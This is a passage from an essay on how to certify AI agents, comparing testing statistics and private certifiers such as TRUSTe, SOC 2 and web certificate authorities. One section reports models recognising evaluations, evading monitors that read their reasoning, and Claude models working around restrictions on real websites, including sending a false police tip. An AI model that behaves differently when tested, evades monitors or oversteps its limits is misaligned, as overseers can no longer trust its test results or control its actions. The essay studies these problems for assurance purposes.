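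One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of invoices are hard, and that two separately written programs each make errors on 10% of the hard invoices and on none of the easy ones. Each program has an overall error rate of one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one invoice in a million. But both are wrong on one in 10,000, even though neither team copied from the other.

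Testing cannot easily rule out such overlaps. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in ten million hours. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. They might then assume the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

The question matters again because language models have made it easy to produce extra versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Programs written by a single model probably vary less than programs written by 27 students. Kim and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes.

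Copies of one agent share every fault, but payments at all 2,000 firms count as evidence about the same version. Two agents from different vendors may share a model, so a firm that uses one to approve the other's payments should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

Knight and Leveson also criticised running two versions of a program on many cases and treating every agreement as a correct answer, because a mistake that both versions make is then counted as a success. Assessors who use one model to grade another face the same problem.

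### Using evidence from outside the test

Assessors certifying a system always know more about it than how many trials it has passed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a way to combine a test record with what an assessor already believes. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the result.

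Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal, *ε*. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below a required limit *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*].

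The table applies this to the invoice agent, with a goal of one error in a million and a required limit of one in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets its goal | Clean payments needed for 95% confidence in the limit | Days of live use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 | 17 |
| 50% | 327,000 | 10 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 2.5 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs slightly more evidence than the rule of three requires, while one who starts out 95% confident needs no testing. The prior confidence therefore has to be justified, and Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, simulation, and the verification of simple safety subsystems. They accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

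Littlewood and Strigini had doubted that anyone could usually justify such strong beliefs about software. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents will be very rare. Agents have only a short history, so a prior of 90% would be hard to defend for them unless it was based on something simpler than the model.

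Failure records also need to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without giving their type, the assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious. The invoice agent's log should likewise separate bills wrongly held from bills wrongly paid.

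Some outcomes are also hard to observe. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the car may never have been in danger. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad do not model the uncertainty this adds. Similarly, a firm that blocks a suspicious payment cannot tell whether the block was needed unless someone investigates the bill.

Conservative methods can also apply some evidence from an old version to a new one, if the assessor has reason to believe that the update did not make the system worse. A vendor that wrote the update may have such a reason, but one that rents a hosted model may know only that the model has changed.

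### Proving small parts and limiting losses

Mathematical proof avoids the need for billions of trials, but it covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problems at the time. Proof tools have since improved, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

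The part of the invoice agent best suited to proof is the small separate program that enforces the payment limit. Engineers might be able to prove that it never releases more than $10,000 at once or more than a fixed total each day. The proof would hold whatever the model did, even after an update, as long as every payment had to pass through the program.

Such a limit also makes a very low error rate less necessary. UK nuclear industry guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

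With a daily cap of $50,000 and a guarantee that someone notices an error within two days, a firm could lose at most $100,000. But if one fault affected all 2,000 firms, their combined losses could reach $200 million, so the vendor or its insurer would probably also want a cap across all customers. Neither cap would stop a steady run of small wrong payments, so a firm would still need to check a sample of its payments.

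### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying neural networks in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate covers. Then a testing tool estimates whether the system stays below that rate. The tool makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tool uses that distribution to calculate how often the model would give a wrong answer. A second tool averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

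Levy and Perl apply the method to an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured results. The statistical formula they use for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to get the margin down to one in a billion at 99% confidence. At a million samples a second, this would take 73,000 years. The simpler zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion clean samples for the same confidence. (A rate per sample would still have to be converted into a rate per hour.)

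The tool uses a normal curve to estimate failure rates much lower than its samples could show directly. But a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the centre of the curve, and a sample of a few thousand scores rarely contains anything beyond four. A statistical check of the curve's fit therefore gives the assessor almost no evidence about the part of the curve that the certificate depends on.

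Levy and Perl report that language model scores often fail the normality check when the alterations are typing errors. In one experiment, the tool still estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, so it would not cover prompt injection, one of the invoice agent's main risks.

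The first stage is more useful because it would require an authority to publish an acceptable failure rate before anyone runs a test, which few of the regimes for AI do. Assessors could also repeat the test after an update without access to the model's internals. For an agent with a target of one error in 100,000, they could count errors in a large enough sample.

### Tests that do not represent real use

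All these calculations depend on tests that resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Levy and Perl cite research in which small formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases.

Writing tests that cover an agent's duties is also difficult. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* compared ways of automatically generating test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. The method it proposed covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on the paper's list, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative. The paper also describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because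 a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test set of names without accents would not have revealed the fault.

Volkswagen deliberately created the kind of mismatch that was accidental in these examples. American regulators measured exhaust emissions by running cars on rollers through a published driving cycle. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from data including steering wheel position, speed and the length of the run, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

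Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen first offered a software fix, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted the deception, which involved software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

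More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars would have passed those too. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test cars under other conditions found in normal driving. The European Union added on-road tests for new models from September 2017, at first allowing nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

### Models that recognise a test

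An AI model can also behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes it harder to solve the problem by inspecting that reasoning.

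Signs of awareness weaken the statistical argument, although they do not prove that a model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. Suppose the invoice agent recognises a share *r* of its tests and makes no errors in those, but behaves in the rest as it does in normal use. Only the unrecognised tests then count as evidence, and the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If the agent recognises 90% of 300,000 tests, a clean record excludes only error rates above one in 10,000, and if it recognises all of them, the record excludes no error rate at all. Assessors have no reliable way to measure *r*.

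The equivalent of Volkswagen's road test would be to check real payments, preferably a random sample that the agent cannot tell apart from the rest. The vendor can make its tests more realistic before release, but a realistic test may have real effects.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

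Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents further incidents of the same kind, though it may make tests easier for a model to recognise.

A vendor can get some of the evidence it needs from a shadow run, in which the agent processes real invoices while the firm's staff continue to make the payments. But a shadow run cannot show how suppliers or fraudsters would respond to the agent's actions, because the agent takes none. To learn that, the vendor would have to let the agent pay some bills, perhaps at a few firms and under a low daily cap. At 20 firms instead of 2,000, the agent would need 30 months to make 300,000 payments.

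## Private seals, audit reports and web certificates, from the 1990s

Even a well-designed test is of little use if the assessor misreports the result to please the company paying for it. Website seals, pollution audits, company security reports and web certificates provide fairly good evidence about when assessors report honestly despite this incentive.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the oldest private certifiers, started with backers who wanted accurate results. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, many of which posed serious risks of shock and fire. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire, and UL grew out of his work in 1894. Electronic Design reports that UL began as a bureau of the fire insurers' national board and carried out its first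 test, on a non-combustible insulation material, in March 1894. Insurers paid for the fires, so lenient testing would have cost them money. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but its inspectors also visit factories to check that products still match the samples tested. AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents, again links certification to insurance.

### TRUSTe and website privacy seals

Website privacy seals had no such backers. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its seal. In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such private schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and user complaints.

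*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular on the web, using a popularity ranking from an American internet provider. It took its measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in each web form they found and counted the messages that followed. To look for spyware, they installed each program a site offered, using a virtual computer. They also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

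| Seal | Sites with the seal | Share untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

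By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's sample, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site a little less after seeing the seal.

Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's checks did not keep them out. Economists call this adverse selection. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of advertisers' offers. A single email address given to the site received 485 messages a week.

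The share of untrustworthy members rose as TRUSTe grew. In January 1998 it had 28 members, none of them untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. By January 2006 it had 1,554, counting all members and not just the popular sites, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. Edelman judged former members by their current behaviour, so the trend reflects who joined and left, and cannot show whether individual sites got worse.

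TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking but do not contradict Edelman's count. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its downloads could contain, so a site might obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practices in general. If so, TRUSTe was verifying sites against requirements that did not match what its users needed.

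Enforcement was also weak by TRUSTe's own standards. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that listed only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The Better Business Bureau, an American network of business associations, ran the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the bureau evaluated each one in detail. Three of the seal's 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. Three or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the difference is only suggestive. But among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for this seal was negative, though too uncertain to support a conclusion.

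The stricter scheme also failed to grow. It had issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog, and then closed to new applicants. The bureau's less demanding Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

The FTC's complaint against TRUSTe alleged that the company had failed to carry out promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe had also let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. The company agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to report to the FTC every year on how it recertified sites under children's privacy rules, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe,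 Privacy Certification Company* (2014). Visitors could not have noticed the missed reviews, because the seal looked the same whether or not a site had been recertified.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Edelman could not separate the effect of who paid TRUSTe from that of its undemanding rules. A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, tested the payment arrangement more directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their environmental audits, and reported the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

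From 1996, factories with high pollution potential needed an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in the air and water. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

Factories could buy an audit report for as little as $200. Those in the trial's control group paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so auditors were evidently skipping many of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

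The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned 233 to a new system at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- *Random assignment*: The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- *Payment from a central pool*: Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from money the researchers had raised. It covered the measurements and a small profit.
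- *Back-checks*: Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- *Pay for accuracy*: In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of airborne-particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, a range in which an invented reading would attract little attention.

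| Factories | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

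Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at factories in the new system than in the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for some of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

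Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

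The trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

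The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade if back-checkers and auditors began to collude, which a two-year trial could not rule out.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to software

An insurer, a regulator or a large platform could assign assessors to agent vendors and pay the assessors a flat fee from a common fund. This would depart from current practice, since in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Rules on the independence of AI auditors will have to deal with the same conflict of interest.

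Even infrequent back-checks would deter habitual cheating. If a second team re-examined 20% of reports, an assessor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-examined. For the invoice agent, one assessor might judge 5,000 past payments, and a second would then judge 1,000 of them without seeing the first assessor's answers.

Software is harder to re-measure than pollution. Pollution limits are numerical, and two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. But two good security testers may find different flaws in the same agent, so a disagreement would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Paying them to agree might also encourage both to run simple, predictable tests. Repeat measurement suits countable errors, such as wrong payments, much better than open-ended searches for weaknesses.

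An agent may also change in the ten days before a back-check, so the vendor would have to keep the tested version available. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would with an agent connected to several accounting systems. Finally, the Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but if nobody can restrict an unsafe agent, accurate reports may not change its vendor's behaviour.

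### SOC 2 reports

Software companies already buy a private audit called SOC 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established these reports in 2011, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* (2026). Only an accounting firm can issue one, and the company under audit chooses and pays the firm, much as in Gujarat's old arrangement.

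The company describes its system and its controls, the procedures it uses to manage risks. The auditor then compares these with the AICPA's criteria. The security criteria always apply, while those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

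Suppose a company promises to remove employees' access to its systems within a day of their leaving. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period it covers and compare their departure dates with the access records. If two of them kept access for a month, the auditor would list both cases as exceptions. The report gives an accountant's opinion, although companies often advertise it as a certificate.

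A SOC 2 report on security would cover who can change the invoice agent's instructions or permissions, but not whether the agent pays the right bills. The optional processing integrity criteria are more relevant because they concern complete and accurate processing, but the auditor tests the vendor's procedures for preventing and catching errors and does not normally estimate the agent's error rate. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to examine a report's scope, the rigour of its tests and its findings before relying on it.

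No general law requires software companies to have a SOC 2 report, but large customers made it a condition of sale because one report can replace many separate inspections of the same supplier. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign that Scytale, a compliance software company, ran on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week. It targeted startups that lacked a SOC 2 report when a prospective customer had just asked for one. Scytale profits when startups worry about this, but the campaign would make little sense if customers were not asking for the reports.

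Buyers' demand creates a market for reports, though not necessarily for strict ones. The seller wants to close a deal quickly, and the buyer may only check that a report exists. A thorough auditor can therefore lose business to a faster one. Strict Common Criteria laboratories complained that this happened to them.

### The Delve allegations and the accountants' response

Many companies now use automated platforms that collect evidence for a SOC 2 audit and put them in touch with an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver alleged that Delve, a startup that runs one of these platforms, fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

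The group based its case partly on 494 leaked reports. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* repeats the allegation that 493 of them were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors. None of the 259 Type II reports recorded a security incident. The allegations remain unproven. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes them and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

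Templates could explain identical wording in the general parts of a report, but not identical test results or conclusions written before the client had described its system, both of which DeepDelver also alleged. The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than Cyber Matters suggests when it compares the odds to a miracle. A SOC 2 report only has to describe serious incidents, and many of the clients were startups. If each had a 1% chance of a reportable incident, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one.

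Several of Delve's clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced moves to rival platforms before anyone had settled the facts. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company and its startup accelerator, Y Combinator, had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if a certification is flawed, the companies that relied on it may themselves face legal liability.

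The AICPA has warned about similar problems across the market without naming Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the institute is concerned that some firms rely too heavily on automated platforms and produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Such work does not meet professional standards.

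Accounting firms already review one another's work. In May 2026 the AICPA told these reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often too small a sample. If reviewers suspect a problem, they may select about five files from different partners at the firm, compare them with each other and with earlier reports, and consider whether the auditors had enough time for the work. A firm that fails the review may have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed audits.

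Comparing reports should catch careless copying, but it could miss evidence invented separately for each client. Peer reviewers mainly examine the auditor's files, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers went to the factory and measured again. For a SOC 2 report, the equivalent would be for a second auditor to visit the client and sample its access records directly.

Little public evidence exists on how common poor SOC 2 audits are. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026), a study by a company that sells compliance software, identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms in the AICPA's peer review records. The AICPA is revising its general standards for this kind of examination, including those on evidence and risk assessment, but had not issued final versions by 22 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

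### Web certificates and the DigiNotar breach

Web certificates cover far more systems than any of these schemes, and browser makers have much more power over the certifiers than SOC 2 buyers have over auditors. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser receives an encryption key and must verify that it belongs to that site. A certificate authority, usually a private company, checks that an applicant controls a domain name and then signs a certificate linking the name to the applicant's key. For some certificates, it also checks the organisation's legal identity.

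Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. In 2011, nearly any authority on the list could issue a working certificate for any website, even without the owner's permission, so a site's security depended on the weakest authority. If a browser trusted 100 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 63%.

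DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the government's online services. Intruders entered its network in June 2011. They created their first false certificate on 10 July and 531 in all, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Attackers used one for Google to direct people in Iran to fake versions of Google's sites, and browsers accepted the connection as genuine. The attack affected 298,140 internet addresses.

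DigiNotar revoked some of the false certificates but kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The breach became public when someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning from Google's Chrome browser and wrote about it on a forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, but most other websites had no such protection. The Dutch government learned of the incident on 29 August, 50 days after the first false certificate was issued.

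Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired to investigate, found that the certificate authority had neglected basic security. A single weak password gave access to all its certificate servers. DigiNotar had nevertheless passed outside audits against a European standard for certificate authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to customers and the government.

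### How browser makers changed the system

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority by removing it from their lists of trusted authorities. After the number of false certificates became known, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla stopped trusting any of DigiNotar's certificates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September 2011, whereas TRUSTe paid $200,000 and stayed in business.

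Browser makers have a stronger incentive to be strict than an assessor that can lose a client, because their own users rely on the certificates and the authorities do not choose which browser makers judge them. But removing an authority also harms websites that did nothing wrong. Dutch public services depended on DigiNotar, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the government time to replace certificates.

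Browser makers have since found less disruptive ways to remove authorities. When Google lost confidence in Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, it withdrew trust in stages during 2018. In 2024 it announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after a date in November but still accept earlier ones, so websites could move to another authority as their certificates expired. A certifier of agents could similarly bar a bad assessor from issuing new certificates and, if the existing ones were safe enough to keep, leave them valid while vendors arranged new assessments.

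Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which uses public logs to address the secrecy that let the DigiNotar attack continue. Chrome has required it for newly issued certificates since April 2018. A certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs and receives signed, dated promises that the certificate will appear in them. Chrome rejects certificates that come without enough of these promises.

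A log is designed so that its operator cannot secretly change old entries. The log's software calculates a short digital fingerprint for each certificate, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing any entry changes the final fingerprint, which outsiders can record and compare. Proving that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

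In September 2015 Google discovered from the public logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said it had done so as part of an internal test. But a log does not prevent a false certificate, and it helps only if someone reads it. The internet company Cloudflare learned only in September 2025 that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for one of Cloudflare's services since February 2024, although they had been in the public logs all along.

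Similar logs would help with other certificates. If TRUSTe had been required to log each annual review publicly, anyone could have counted the missing ones. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, and outsiders could compare 494 of Delve's only because someone leaked them. A public log for agents could record the assessor, the version assessed, the operating scope and any revocation without revealing the vendor's secrets.

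Automation made certificates cheap enough for nearly every website. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues them free through a process that requires no human involvement. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and the authority replies with a random value for the server to publish at a particular address. The authority checks for the value from several places on the internet and signs the certificate if it finds it. Let's Encrypt issues millions of certificates a day. It depends on sponsors and donors, so it does not lose income when it turns an applicant away.

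Mass issuance also means that one mistake can affect millions of certificates. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt found that a software bug had made it skip a required check for about three million certificates. Industry rules required it to revoke them within five days. It revoked about 1.7 million but left more than a million in place, because revoking them would have broken websites that had not yet installed replacements.

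A more basic weakness of revocation is that the browser has to learn of it. Browsers traditionally checked with the authority whether a certificate was still valid, but most accepted the certificate if they received no reply, since the authorities' servers were often slow. An attacker who controlled the user's connection could therefore block the check, and the browser would accept a revoked certificate. A browser can enforce an expiry date without contacting the authority, so browser makers have pushed for shorter certificate lifetimes.

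In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months, although the browser makers supported it. Apple then announced that its browser would enforce the limit anyway, and the other large browser makers followed. In April 2025 both groups agreed to a series of further cuts. The table shows the limits and how long, on average, a certificate stolen at a random point in its life would remain valid.

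| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Average validity left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days | 413 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. Even six days would be a long time for the invoice agent, because it makes so many payments.

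Website certificates can be short-lived because checking control of a domain takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Assessing how an agent behaves takes much longer. A workable compromise might be an agent certificate that lasts a few days and is renewed only if a program confirms that the model version, tools and permissions have not changed since the assessment. The assessor would repeat the full examination less often, or when one of these changed.

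### Identity and conduct

A web certificate establishes who controls a domain and gives no assurance about how they behave. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, reported in 2021 that more than 80% of phishing sites used encrypted connections, which need a certificate. The authorities that issued the certificates had not necessarily made a mistake, because someone who registers a misleading domain name does control it.

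Checking an organisation's legal identity does not solve the problem. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name. Some browsers displayed the name beside the web address. The certificate authority had verified the company correctly, but many visitors would have mistaken it for the better-known Stripe, a payments company registered in Delaware.

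Users also misunderstood the padlock that browsers displayed for encrypted connections. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants knew what it meant. Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon in 2023, partly because people took it as a sign that a website was trustworthy.

A certificate for the invoice agent could similarly let a bank confirm which vendor's agent had sent a payment request. An agent with a valid certificate could still pay a fraudster. But if the agent turned out to be faulty, the bank would know which requests to block.

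## Software that trades and drives, from 2010

Software already trades shares and drives vehicles without a person approving each step. Trading regulators require firms to put limits on the software, and they hold named people responsible for those limits, but they do not approve the software itself. Vehicle regulators disagree about whether anyone should approve a driving system before it goes on the road.

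### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its software cost it over $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

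The fault was in a router, a program that took a customer's "parent" order and filled it by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if it ran, even when the parent order was complete.

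In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

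When trading opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

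Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

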